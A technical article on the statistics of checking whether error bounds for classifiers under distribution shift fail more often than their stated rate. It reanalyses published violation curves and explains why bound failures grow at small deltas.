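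- Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is under 1% takes 299 independent pairs without a violation. If one violation occurs, it takes 473.
- Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean pairs.

Each pair requires a trained model, a set of trained critics and a labelled target sample. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, count violations in the same way to check decisions made under uncertainty, and they say a reliable judgement needs massive validation samples. With about a hundred pairs, counting violations can support a claim about delta = 0.05, but it cannot show that the bound is valid at 0.01, even if no pair fails. It can still show that the bound is invalid if the excess is large enough to detect in a small sample.

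### Testing several deltas

If a researcher draws the whole curve and then tests the delta with the worst excess, that excess may be due to chance, because the curve covers many deltas. Tygert makes the same point about calibration plots, where about five of a hundred valid 95% intervals will miss the true value.

One remedy is a band around y = x that a curve with independent, valid p-values would leave only 5% of the time. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of constant width that extends sqrt(ln(20) / (2n)) above the line, or 12.9 percentage points for 90 pairs. At delta = 0.01, the observed rate must reach nearly 14% to leave the band, although four violations, or 4.4%, are significant when a researcher tests that delta alone. The band is useful around delta = 0.3, but it is far too wide for the small deltas that matter most in safety applications.

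It is better to choose a few deltas before seeing the data and split the 5% among them. With three deltas, each test uses a threshold of about 1.7%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it remains valid even though the points on the curve are dependent.

The researcher can also fix an order and test each delta at the full 5%, stopping at the first test that finds no excess. If the test at 0.001 finds none, the researcher makes no claim about 0.01. Uddin and colleagues cite this principle for a search over safety thresholds, but their algorithm skips thresholds that fail the test and accepts the first that passes. The principle does not cover this, because each further attempt adds another chance to pass by luck.

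### Pairs that share data

All the binomial figures so far assume that pairs are independent, but benchmark pairs are not. Rosenfeld and Garg use 11 datasets and train models on each with several methods. Models trained on the same dataset share an architecture, source images and target images. An unlucky target sample can therefore lower several bounds at once, and a shift that makes the critic assumption false for one training method may well make it false for the others.

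Elsewhere, when comparing loss functions for training critics, the paper notes that the samples are not independent and uses a paired test. Pairing removes the differences between shifts that affect both losses equally, but the test still treats the shifts as independent.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the 90 pairs are 30 shifts with three training methods each, and the three bounds on a shift always fail together. Three violations on one shift are then a single unlucky event counted three times. At delta = 0.01, the chance of three or more violations is 26%, compared with 6% if the pairs were independent.

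Real dependence is weaker than this. For groups of m pairs, the effective number of independent pairs is roughly

n / (1 + (m - 1) r),

where r is the correlation between violations in the same group. With 90 pairs in groups of three and r = 0.5, this is 45. A clean record then leaves an upper limit of 6.4% rather than 3.3%. If all pairs from one dataset stood or fell together, the effective number would be 11, and the limit would be 24%. Nobody can estimate r well from a handful of violations, so it is worth reporting limits for more than one value.

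Resampling by dataset avoids choosing a value for r. Tygert's calibration plots already use a version of resampling, with 20 grey curves computed from forecasts drawn at random with replacement. For violation curves, the draw should be over whole datasets:

1. Draw 11 datasets at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every pair from each dataset drawn, and compute the violation curve.
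3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and plot the range that covers the middle 90% of the curves at each delta.

Resampling datasets works best at larger deltas, where violations are spread over several datasets. If all the violations come from one dataset, about 35% of the resampled benchmarks omit it and have no violations. If there are no violations to begin with, every resampled curve is zero and the range has no width, which would wrongly suggest certainty. At small deltas, it may be more useful to leave out each dataset in turn, redraw the curve, and check whether the excess remains.

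Whether violations cluster matters as well as how many there are. If three violations were scattered at random over 90 pairs, the chance that all three would fall on the same shift is about one in 3,900. Lopez describes a test from finance, proposed by Christoffersen, that checks whether exceptions follow one another in time as well as whether their total is right. A risk model that doesn't account for changes in volatility can have the right total over a year but too many exceptions in turbulent weeks. Violations of an error bound can cluster by dataset in the same way.

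Markov's inequality gives a test for an excess that needs no assumption about dependence between the pairs. If the theorem's guarantee holds for every pair, the expected violation rate is at most delta, so the chance that the observed rate reaches 20 times delta is at most 5%. With 90 pairs, the test is demanding at delta = 0.01, where it requires 18 violations. It requires only two at delta = 0.001, the same number as the binomial test, and one at delta = 0.0005.

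### What a single violation can prove

Rosenfeld and Garg argue in their Appendix E that the only rigorous way to refute the critic assumption would be to fix delta and show that the share of shifts in violation is significantly larger than delta. They never observed this, so they write that "we cannot conclude that the assumption is ever false".

That is right for an ordinary violation, but not for one with a very small critical delta. If one pair in 90 has a critical delta of 0.008, luck is a good explanation, since 90 valid p-values could easily include one that small. But if a pair has a critical delta of one in a million, after allowing for measurement error in the target error, then either the critic assumption is false for that pair or its samples were of a kind that occurs at most once in a million draws. Rosenfeld and Garg use the same reasoning in the same appendix to confirm the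 assumption for individual shifts at delta = 10^-6. They add that enough samples can establish whether the assumption holds for any shift. If the argument can confirm the assumption for a single shift, it should also be able to refute it.

Because the researcher picks the smallest p-value from 90 pairs, the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 90. A p-value of one in a million becomes 0.00009, which is still very strong evidence. At the 5% level, a pair refutes the assumption if its critical delta is below 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. The correction is valid under any dependence between pairs, including when they share datasets.

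In the example, the pair with the 15-point gap had a critical delta of 0.00012 if the target error is treated as known. Multiplying this by 90 gives a corrected p-value of 0.011, so the pair would refute the assumption even though no count on the curve at delta = 0.01 or 0.001 was significant. With the error measured on the same 1,000 target images, the critical delta is 0.0036 and the corrected p-value is 0.32, so the pair no longer refutes the assumption.

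The gap needed for a refutation shrinks as the samples grow. With measured errors and 90 pairs, it falls from 17.3 percentage points with 1,000 images on each side to 5.5 points with 10,000. An experiment designed to find failures of the critic assumption would therefore do better with a few very large target samples than with many small ones, but a benchmark meant to represent many kinds of shift needs many samples, even if they are small.

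A less cautious test could detect smaller gaps. A researcher can estimate the standard error of the gap from how much the scores of individual images vary, instead of using Hoeffding's worst-case range. In the tumour example, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, including the error in the target estimate. A gap of 8 points would then have a p-value of roughly 0.0001, which would stay below 0.01 after the Bonferroni correction. The test relies on a normal approximation, which is less reliable far into the tail, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof in Rosenfeld and Garg's sense.

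Counting violations still works better when many pairs fail slightly. Six pairs with critical deltas of 0.005 would all miss the Bonferroni threshold, but six violations in 90 at delta = 0.01 have a probability of only 0.0003 if the pairs are independent. The count would show that the assumption fails somewhere, but not for which pairs, since one or two of the six violations might be due to chance.

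A single extreme pair identifies the shift. Its gap equals the shortfall apart from sampling error, so subtracting the margin of error from the gap gives a lower limit for the shortfall. For example, if the gap is 15 points with 10,000 images on each side, the margin is 5.5 points and the shortfall is at least 9.5 points, at 95% confidence across all 90 pairs.

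## What the published violation curves show

Three papers plot violation curves for the disagreement discrepancy bound and reach different conclusions about small deltas. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg reported that the observed violation rate lies at or below delta. In 2025, Mishra and Liu reported that a tighter version of the bound fails slightly too often over a small range of deltas. Later that year, Marchant and colleagues reported that the original bound also fails too often when delta is small. None of the papers gives the counts behind its curves, but the first two have coverage tables precise enough to recover the number of violations at a few deltas.

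### The 2023 curve

Rosenfeld and Garg used 11 image datasets. Some of the shifts are artificial, such as frost or pixelation added to small photographs. Others come from differences in when or how the images were made. For example, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 is tested on later ones, and a classifier trained on product photographs is tested on clip art. The networks were trained with five methods: ordinary training on labelled source images, two methods that also use unlabelled target images (FixMatch and BN-adapt), and two domain-adversarial methods (DANN and CDAN). The violation curve excludes the domain-adversarial models because the critic assumption is less plausible for them.

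For the other models, every coverage rate in the main results is a multiple of 1/90. This fits 30 shifts with three training methods each, although the paper does not state the number of shift-method pairs. Its dataset list has 32 shifts, but Mishra and Liu list only 30 in the data Rosenfeld and Garg released. The two missing shifts test a tumour classifier, trained on images from three hospitals, on images from a fourth and a fifth. The curve therefore probably excluded the benchmark's closest match to the hospital example.

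The table gives the results for models without domain-adversarial training. The violation counts are inferred from the coverage rates, and the mean absolute error is the average distance between the bound and the true error.

| critic | delta | coverage | implied violations | mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0 of 90 | 0.281 |
| logits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0 of 90 | 0.174 |
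| logits | 0.01 | 0.989 | 1 of 90 | 0.150 |
| logits | no concentration term | 0.756 | 22 of 90 | 0.083 |

Dropping the concentration term is the same as setting delta to 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The three logit rows are therefore points on one violation curve, with violation rates of 0% at delta = 0.001, 1.1% at 0.01 and 24.4% at 1.

A violation curve never falls as delta grows, so this one cannot exceed 24.4%. Above delta = 0.244 it must lie below y = x, no matter how the bound behaves at small deltas. Its position over most of the range from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't show whether the bound is safe at small deltas.

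At delta = 0.01, the table doesn't quite fit the description "at or below", because one violation in 90 is 1.1% and the permitted rate is 1%. The failing bound was only 0.11 percentage points too low, so the observed rate exceeds the permitted rate over a narrow range of deltas. With 1,000 test images on each side, for example, the pair's bound would start to fail at a delta of about 0.009, and the curve would be above the line only from there to 0.011, which a reader could easily miss on a plot.

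This tiny excess is a single violation in 90 pairs, so it is weak evidence either way. The absence of violations at delta = 0.001 is also weak evidence, because a bound that failed 1% of the time, ten times too often, would have no violations in 90 independent pairs about 40% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that the desired violation rate "is always satisfied", but 90 pairs are too few to establish that at these deltas.

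The bound compares well with the tested alternatives, which estimate target error from a classifier's confidence scores. Without adjustment, these estimates are usually too low. The thresholded-confidence method of Garg and colleagues had the best coverage among them, but its unadjusted estimate was at least as high as the true error for only 30% of pairs.

To make the comparison fairer, Rosenfeld and Garg added safety margins to the estimates. They used all but one dataset to learn how far to shift or scale each method's estimates to reach a chosen coverage, then tested the result on the remaining dataset. When they aimed for 1% violations, the adjusted estimates had two to four violations in 90, or 2.2% to 4.4%. The logit bound at delta = 0.01 was violated less often and was tighter, with a mean absolute error of 0.150, compared with 0.232 to 0.467 for the adjusted estimates.

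### A tighter bound with six violations

Mishra and Liu presented overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. ODD puts less pressure on the critic to disagree with the classifier on target images that resemble source images, which usually lowers the bound. Mishra and Liu computed ODD and the 2023 bound from the network features that Rosenfeld and Garg released, for the same five training methods.

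The evaluation also added a text dataset of online comments, some of them toxic. The comments labeled "black" form the target, and the rest form the source. The classifier's true target error was about 35%. The 2023 bound was 42% and the ODD bound was 37%, so both held, and ODD was closer to the true error.

With this extra pair, the coverage rates for models without domain-adversarial training fit a total of 91 pairs. The violation counts below are again inferred:

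| critic | delta | 2023 bound: violations | 2023 bound: mean absolute error | ODD: violations | ODD: mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| features | 0.01 | 0 of 91 | 0.284 | 1 of 91 | 0.254 |
| logits | 0.01 | 1 of 91 | 0.153 | 6 of 91 | 0.119 |
| logits | no concentration term | 29 of 91 | 0.100 | 46 of 91 | 0.094 |

With logits, ODD reduces the mean absolute error from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage falls from 0.989 to 0.934. Its observed violation rate at delta = 0.01 is therefore 6.6%, more than six times the rate that delta allows. Mishra and Liu write that ODD "marginally overshoots" the allowed rate for a small range of deltas. The difference of 5.6 percentage points may look marginal on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

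If the 91 pairs were independent, the probability of six or more violations of a calibrated bound would be about 0.0003. The lower 95% confidence limit for ODD's violation rate is almost 3%, about three times delta.

Dependence between pairs weakens this evidence. If the three training methods always failed together, the six violations would come from two shifts, and the probability of at least two failures among 30 shifts would be 3.6%. If all pairs from one dataset failed together, a single dataset could account for all six, and the probability of at least one such dataset would be about 10%. The coverage table does not identify the failing pairs. A real excess still seems the better explanation, because complete dependence within datasets is an extreme assumption.

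Since the curve never falls, the observed violation rate is at least 6.6% for every delta above 0.01. The observed rate therefore exceeds delta from 0.01 to at least 0.066, a range that includes the common choice of 0.05.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the text, Mishra and Liu report that 89 of 94 predictions were valid for both methods, whereas the tables imply 84 of 91. The text's figures would mean four or five ODD violations in 94 pairs, with binomial probabilities of 0.015 and 0.003 respectively, so the excess would still be significant if the pairs were independent. Mishra and Liu also describe ODD as always valid with critics on features, but its coverage of 0.989 in the table implies one violation.

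The paper uses a paired t-test to check whether ODD is tighter than the 2023 bound (p ≈ 0.0000002), but it reports no test of the violation counts. In its tables, ODD alone failed on six pairs and the 2023 bound alone failed on one. If the two methods were equally likely to be the one that failed on these seven pairs, ODD would fail on at least six of them about 6% of the time, even if the pairs were independent. The evidence that ODD fails more often than delta allows is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fails more often than the 2023 bound.

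### The 2025 replication

Marchant and colleagues released their paper in December 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They reran the 2023 experiments with Rosenfeld and Garg's code on 130 shift-model pairs, covering all five training methods and using critics on logits. They compared the 2023 surrogate loss with a new one whose optimisation leads, in the limit, to the largest possible disagreement discrepancy.

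The new surrogate gave the larger discrepancy for almost 80% of the pairs. No other term in the bound depends on the surrogate, so the bound was higher for those pairs. Marchant and colleagues report that the new surrogate is better calibrated than the old one for most values of delta, but that both have higher violation rates than specified when delta is small.

A lower violation curve is always safer, but it is not always better calibrated. Raising a bound can only lower its violation curve, which brings the curve closer to y = x where it was above the line and moves it further away where it was below.

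The text doesn't give the violation rates or the delta at which the excess begins. With 130 pairs, one failure is a violation rate of about 0.0077, so a single failing pair puts the curve above the line at any smaller delta where its bound still fails. An excess at small deltas could come from one such pair or from many, and the implications for a user would be very different.

Marchant and colleagues conclude more broadly that the critic assumption does not always hold in practice and that this can lead to violations. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no grounds to conclude that the assumption sometimes fails.

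### How far the 2023 and 2025 results conflict

Marchant and colleagues do not explain why their curve for the 2023 surrogate differs from the one published in 2023. The papers differ in several ways that could affect a violation curve, but the reported results do not show which of these differences, if any, is responsible.

The replication and Rosenfeld and Garg's study differ partly in their pairs of shifts and training methods. Thirty shifts with five training methods would make 150 pairs, which matches the total of the 90 and 60 implied by Rosenfeld and Garg's two groups of models. The replication has 130 pairs, and the paper does not list them.

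It is also unclear whether the 2025 curve includes domain-adversarial models, because its caption does not list the training methods. In the 2023 results, Rosenfeld and Garg's coverage of 0.750 for domain-adversarial models implies 15 violations in 60 pairs at delta = 0.01. Adding these pairs to the other 90 would raise the observed violation rate from 1.1% to 10.7%, which would put the curve well above y = x at this delta.

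Rerunning the same method can change the curve. Like the original, Mishra and Liu's rerun found one violation of the 2023 bound at delta = 0.01, but the bound was too low by 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.11. With 1,000 test images on each side, the critical delta would be about 0.002 instead of 0.009, so the observed violation rate would exceed the desired rate for deltas from 0.002 to 0.011. Without the concentration term, the number of violations rose from 22 to 29, and the additional text dataset can explain at most one of the seven additional violations.

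The papers may conflict less than their wording suggests. The 2023 table already implies a slight excess of violations near delta = 0.01, and a single pair could make that excess visible at smaller deltas. But the same wording would also fit a replication in which many pairs failed badly.

Rosenfeld and Garg released their code and the networks' features, and Mishra and Liu describe replication from these as seamless. A researcher could use the released data to compute each pair's gap and critical delta, then draw the curve separately for each training method. This would show whether the excess comes from one pair, one dataset or the domain-adversarial models.

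### What fewer violations cost

In Rosenfeld and Garg's results, adding the concentration term at delta = 0.01 removed 21 of the logit bound's 22 violations but nearly doubled its mean absolute error. Lowering delta to 0.001 removed the last violation and raised the error much less than switching to critics on features, which nearly doubled it again.

ODD instead lowers the 2023 bound, but by uneven amounts. Where both bounds held, Mishra and Liu found that the 2023 bound was on average 16.1 percentage points above the true error and ODD was 12.3 points above it, a reduction of 3.8 points. On the pairs where only ODD failed, the 2023 bound was 5.4 points above the true error and ODD was 2.5 points below it. That reduction of 7.9 points was about twice as large, even though these pairs had little room for any reduction. An average improvement in tightness can hide this pattern, because a reduction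 is harmless only if the bound stays above the true error.

The new surrogate of Marchant and colleagues makes the bound safer mainly by raising it. They do not report an average distance from the true error for the 130 pairs, but they do list individual bounds for a separate experiment on deliberately altered images. That experiment includes 17 shifts without any alteration, all with ordinarily trained models. The averages over these 17 are:

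| | average | values of 100% | violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| true target error | 38.7% | – | – |
| bound with the 2023 surrogate | 71.1% | 3 | 0 |
| bound with the new surrogate | 80.1% | 7 | 1 |

For photographs with a spatter effect, the true error was 30%. The 2023 surrogate gave a bound of 84.2%, and the new one gave 100%. The authors warn against comparing single rows, because they computed each bound only once and several steps are random. The averages are less sensitive to this randomness, but 17 shifts is still a small sample.

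Seven of the new surrogate's 17 bounds are vacuous but count as successes in the observed violation rate. Its one violation was on a dataset of 13 broad object categories, where the true error was 46.5% and the bound was 44.2%. The violation rate is therefore 5.9% over all 17 shifts, but 10% over the ten shifts where a violation was possible.

The 2023 surrogate's bounds were also much looser here than in the original experiments, averaging 32 percentage points above the true error instead of 15. Marchant and colleagues had to recreate the models because the originals were unavailable, and they used a somewhat different set of datasets. The 2023 surrogate had no violations on these 17 shifts, but this only weakly supports the 2023 curve, because bounds this loose would rarely fail even if the critic were poor.

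## Why the excess grows as delta shrinks

The concentration term is the only part of the disagreement discrepancy bound that depends on delta, and it grows very slowly as delta shrinks. Reducing delta from 0.1 to 0.001 makes it 100 times smaller but increases the term only by a factor of sqrt(ln 1000 / ln 10) = sqrt(3), or about 1.73. With 1,000 test images from each distribution, the term rises from 7.6 to 13.1 percentage points.

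Those extra 5.5 points are enough if only sampling error can make the bound too low, because large sampling errors are very rare. But the term doesn't allow, at any delta, for the critic underestimating the rise in error. If the critic underestimates it by 5 or 10 points, the extra 5.5 may not be enough.

### Sampling error alone

Let D be the part of the bound that comes from data, the observed source error plus the observed discrepancy with the critic. The concentration term guards against D being too low by chance, so its protection depends on sigma, the standard deviation of D.

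The proof of Theorem 3.6 gives each source image a score between -1 and 1 and each target image a score of 0 or 1. The variance of a single score is at most 1 for a source image and at most 1/4 for a target image. The largest possible variance of D is therefore

sigma² = 1/n_S + 1/(4 n_T),

which is half of the constant c in the concentration term, sqrt(c ln(1/delta)). In the noisiest possible case, then,

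concentration term = sigma × sqrt(2 ln(1/delta)).

With 1,000 images on each side, sigma is 0.035, and the term is 2.1 sigma at delta = 0.1, 3.0 sigma at 0.01 and 3.7 sigma at 0.001. D is a sum of 2,000 independent contributions, so it should be approximately normal. If the critic's discrepancy exactly equals that of the true labels, the violation rate is about 1.6% at delta = 0.1, 0.12% at 0.01 and 0.01% at 0.001.

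Even with the largest possible variance, the violation rate is about a sixth of delta when delta is 0.1 and about a tenth when it is 0.001. Sampling error alone therefore makes the bound more conservative, relative to delta, as delta shrinks, but Marchant and colleagues reported the opposite pattern.

### Adding a shortfall

Now suppose the critic's discrepancy is b lower than that of the true labels. By the identity behind the bound, the expected value of D is then the true target error minus b. Part of the concentration term has to make up for b, and only the rest is left to cover sampling error. The violation rate is approximately

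Phi(b/sigma - sqrt(2 ln(1/delta))),

where Phi(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. With 1,000 images on each side and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, b/sigma is 1.41, and the formula gives these rates:

| delta | concentration term | rate with no shortfall | rate with b = 0.05 | rate with b = 0.05, divided by delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
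| 0.1 | 0.076 | 1.6% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.12% | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.131 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 11 |

A smaller delta still makes violations rarer. But from the top row to the bottom, delta falls by a factor of 100 while the observed violation rate falls by a factor of only 22, so the observed rate exceeds delta by a larger and larger factor.

Hoeffding's inequality leads to the same conclusion without a normal approximation. Write t for the concentration term. If t is larger than b, a violation requires a sampling error of at least t - b, and the inequality limits the probability of that to

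exp(-(t - b)²/c) = delta × exp(b(2t - b)/c).

The second factor is how much the shortfall multiplies the upper limit on the violation rate that the inequality can still guarantee. This multiplier grows as delta shrinks, because t grows. In the example, it is 7.7 at delta = 0.1, 27 at 0.01 and 71 at 0.001. Actual violation rates are lower than the guaranteed limits.

### A mixture that looks safe at 0.1

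A shortfall on every pair would put the curve above the line at delta = 0.1 too, and the published curves show no excess there. They are easier to explain if only a few pairs have a shortfall. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a benchmark have a shortfall of 10 percentage points, and the critic overshoots by so much on the others that they never fail. With 1,000 images on each side, the rates are:

| delta | rate among pairs with a shortfall | overall rate | overall rate divided by delta |
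|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 7.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 19% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2% | 0.72% | 72 |

The overall curve crosses y = x at a delta of about 0.07. Above that it looks conservative, even though three-quarters of the affected pairs fail at delta = 0.1. Only a tenth of all pairs are affected, and a delta of 0.1 allows a tenth of all pairs to fail, so the safe 90% offset the failures. At delta = 0.001, only one pair in a thousand may fail, so the same safe pairs offset almost nothing.

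The result doesn't depend on the other pairs being perfectly safe. If their critics only just matched the true labels, the overall rate at delta = 0.1 would be 9.0%, still below the desired 10%, and the rates at smaller deltas would hardly change.

The assumption of maximum variance matters more. Only a very strange classifier and critic would reach it, and in the tumour example the standard deviation of D was about 1.7 percentage points instead of 3.5. This gives the mixture overall rates of 9.2% at delta = 0.1, 3.4% at 0.01 and 0.34% at 0.001. The curve still looks safe at 0.1 and is more than three times too high at the two smaller deltas, but the excess no longer grows without limit. Just below delta = 0.0001 the curve drops back under the line, because the concentration term has become much larger than the shortfall and D varies too little to make up the difference.

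A shortfall of 5 points would cause no excess with this lower variance. The violation rate would be 6.6% at delta = 0.1 and 0.04% at delta = 0.01. The slack in Hoeffding's inequality can therefore offset a small shortfall when it happens to be large enough.

Both calculations also assume that the true target error is known and that the critic is fixed before the test images are sampled. Using the test images to choose the best of 30 critics would lower the rates somewhat.

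The published averages suggest that shortfalls of several points occur. When Rosenfeld and Garg dropped the concentration term, 22 of 90 bounds failed, and those 22 were 7.2 percentage points too low on average. Part of this is sampling error, and averaging only the failures overstates the typical shortfall, so 7.2 points is probably too high an estimate. When Mishra and Liu reran the same bound without the term, the 29 failures were too low by an average of 7.8 points.

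The term was not much larger than the failures it hid. Rosenfeld and Garg's bounds exceeded the true error by an average of about 4.8 points without the term and 15.0 points with it at delta = 0.01. The term therefore averaged about 10 points, close to its value of 10.7 points for 1,000 images on each side.

### More data makes the excess worse

More test images make the bound tighter, and a user would expect them to make it more trustworthy as well. With a shortfall, they make it less so. The concentration term shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, but the shortfall stays where it is. For a single pair with a shortfall of 5 points, at the largest possible variance, the violation rates are:

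| test images on each side | term at delta = 0.01 | rate at delta = 0.1 | rate at delta = 0.01 | rate at delta = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 23% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.076 | 44% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.048 | 85% | 55% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 99% | 92% | 77% |

With unlimited test data, the bound fails for every pair with a shortfall and holds for every pair whose critic overshoots, so the observed violation rate approaches the share of pairs with a shortfall, whatever delta is. In the mixture with 10-point shortfalls, 10,000 images on each side are already enough to make the violation curve almost flat at 10%, down to delta = 0.000001.

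The term stays above the shortfall only if delta is below exp(-b²/c), a limit that shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows. For a 5-point shortfall, the limit is 0.37 with 1,000 images on each side, 0.000045 with 10,000, and about 4 × 10^-44 with 100,000.

Setting the concentration term to zero roughly approximates the large-sample limit, although sampling error in D still pushes some pairs to the wrong side of the bound. Without the term, the bound fails in 22 of 90 pairs for models trained without domain-adversarial methods. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the critic assumption to be less reliable for domain-adversarial models, and their coverage without the term implies 35 failures in 60 pairs, up from 15 at delta = 0.01. Mishra and Liu's rerun implies 43 in 60. If those figures are close to the limit, the bound would fail on a very large test set for more than half of the domain-adversarial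 models at any delta a user might choose.

Rosenfeld and Garg similarly note that larger samples would barely change the results of the adjusted confidence-based estimates they compare with their bound, because some shifts are "unsuitable" for these methods. The same is true of their own bound on a pair with a shortfall. The shift doesn't meet a condition the bound relies on, and more test images only reveal this.

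All of this assumes that the shortfall stays fixed as the test set grows. It does for a given critic, because test images don't change the critic. More training images might produce a better critic, but they wouldn't necessarily remove every cause of shortfalls. Marchant and colleagues proved that the 2023 surrogate loss can miss the largest discrepancy even with infinite data.

Statistical tests can fail in the same way. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) describes two common ways for conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related once others are taken into account, to exceed their promised error rate. In small samples, formulas that are accurate only for large samples can be wrong. In large samples, the tests can fail because the model behind them is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every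 sample size, so it protects the disagreement discrepancy bound from the first problem but not from the second.

Pan and colleagues measure one form of miscalibration by subtracting a threshold from the share of p-values at or below it when the null hypothesis is true. For error bounds, the corresponding quantity is the height of the violation curve above y = x.

### Doubt about the assumption puts a limit on delta

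The examples so far use particular shortfalls, but a more general limit needs no information about their size. Pick a pair at random from some population of shifts and models. A violation can happen either with the critic assumption true or with it false. If it is true, the theorem limits the probability of a violation to delta. If it is false, the probability could be anything up to 1. Therefore

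P(violation) ≤ delta + P(assumption fails).

Suppose the assumption fails for 2% of pairs. The right-hand side is then 12% at delta = 0.1, 3% at 0.01, 2.1% at 0.001 and 2.0001% at one in a million. Reducing delta from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the guarantee by a factor of four, but reducing it from 0.001 to one in a million improves the guarantee by only about 5% and raises the concentration term by 41%.

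No one can guarantee a violation rate below 2%, but the actual rate may be far lower if the shortfalls and the test sets are both small, because the concentration term can then cover most of the shortfalls. With enough test data, the actual rate is also at least 2%, because the bound then fails for every pair with a shortfall.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same argument about the risk of catastrophes. A safety report may put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated, they argue, is the probability of disaster if its own reasoning is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

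P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the first term smaller would barely change the total.

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt that raises a risk estimate of 0.001% to 0.002% raises one of 10% to only 10.001%. Similarly, a violation curve can look sound at delta = 0.1 because a few percentage points of doubt about the critic assumption fit easily within an allowed violation rate of 10%, though they are many times an allowed rate of 0.1%.

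One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. An influential analysis used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk of it producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the chain would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimate itself. The safety case did turn out to have a flaw, because it took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a large risk, but it shows that experts can miss a flaw in an argument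 even when a great deal depends on it.

Ord and colleagues argue that an extremely low risk estimate has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise, although they accept that flawed arguments in general may overstate risk as easily as understate it. Their argument is even stronger for error bounds, because when the critic assumption holds, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality already keeps the violation rate well below delta. The cases where the assumption fails can therefore hardly lower the average.

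They acknowledge that the argument also applies to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion was correct, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the overall probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Others have since applied the argument to law. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider is below 10^-40. It objects that such a number is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger than the chance it describes.

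P(X | not A) is easier to estimate for error bounds than for these catastrophes. Ord and colleagues describe it as the hardest part of their formula to estimate, since nobody can run the disaster many times. For error bounds, we can use a benchmark with hidden labels to measure how often a bound fails, and by how much, when its assumption is false. The estimate applies only to shifts like those in the benchmark.

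### The same pattern in scientific measurements

When D varies little from sample to sample, a pair fails at delta roughly when its shortfall is larger than the concentration term. For a benchmark's violation rate to stay below delta as delta shrinks, shortfalls must therefore become rare extremely quickly as they get larger. With 1,000 images on each side, at most 10% of pairs may have a shortfall above 7.6 points, 1% above 10.7, 0.1% above 13.1, and one in a million above 18.6. Sampling errors become rare this quickly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that shortfalls do.

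Physicists and medical researchers have a long record of errors from sources other than sampling. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined reported uncertainty. If the reported uncertainties were right and the errors were normal, the results would match the second column below. The third column covers the properties of stable particles, which had some of the most consistent measurements in the study.

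| difference, in reported uncertainties | expected share | stable particles | medical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 | 32% | 31% | 47% |
| more than 2 | 4.6% | 9.1% | 18% |
| more than 3 | 0.27% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| more than 5 | 0.00006% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

For stable particles, disagreements are almost exactly as common as expected in the first row, but twice, 12 times and about 12,000 times as common as expected in the next three. Someone who checked only the first row would not see that the physicists had misjudged their uncertainties. A violation curve with a few shortfalls has the same shape, with no noticeable excess at large deltas and a growing excess at small ones.

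Bailey attributes the heavy tails to mistakes and unknown systematic errors, meaning errors that push a measurement in one direction and don't average out. In one case, a German team's value for the gravitational constant differed from the accepted value by 50 times the uncertainty, and it took eight years to trace this to a plausible but wrong assumption about one piece of equipment. Two other explanations that Bailey considers can't account for such heavy tails. If researchers had understated all their uncertainties by the same factor, the differences would still follow a normal distribution, only a wider one. Selective publication would require millions of unpublished studies to produce one false five-sigma result.

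Researchers look for systematic errors by repeating measurements under different conditions, but Bailey notes that these checks are unlikely to catch an error smaller than the expected uncertainty. The concentration term in an error bound similarly hides shortfalls smaller than itself. Better precision doesn't necessarily help, because smaller systematic errors become significant as the reported uncertainty shrinks, and Bailey suggests that this may even make the tails heavier. In the same way, a larger test set shrinks the concentration term, so smaller shortfalls can violate the bound.

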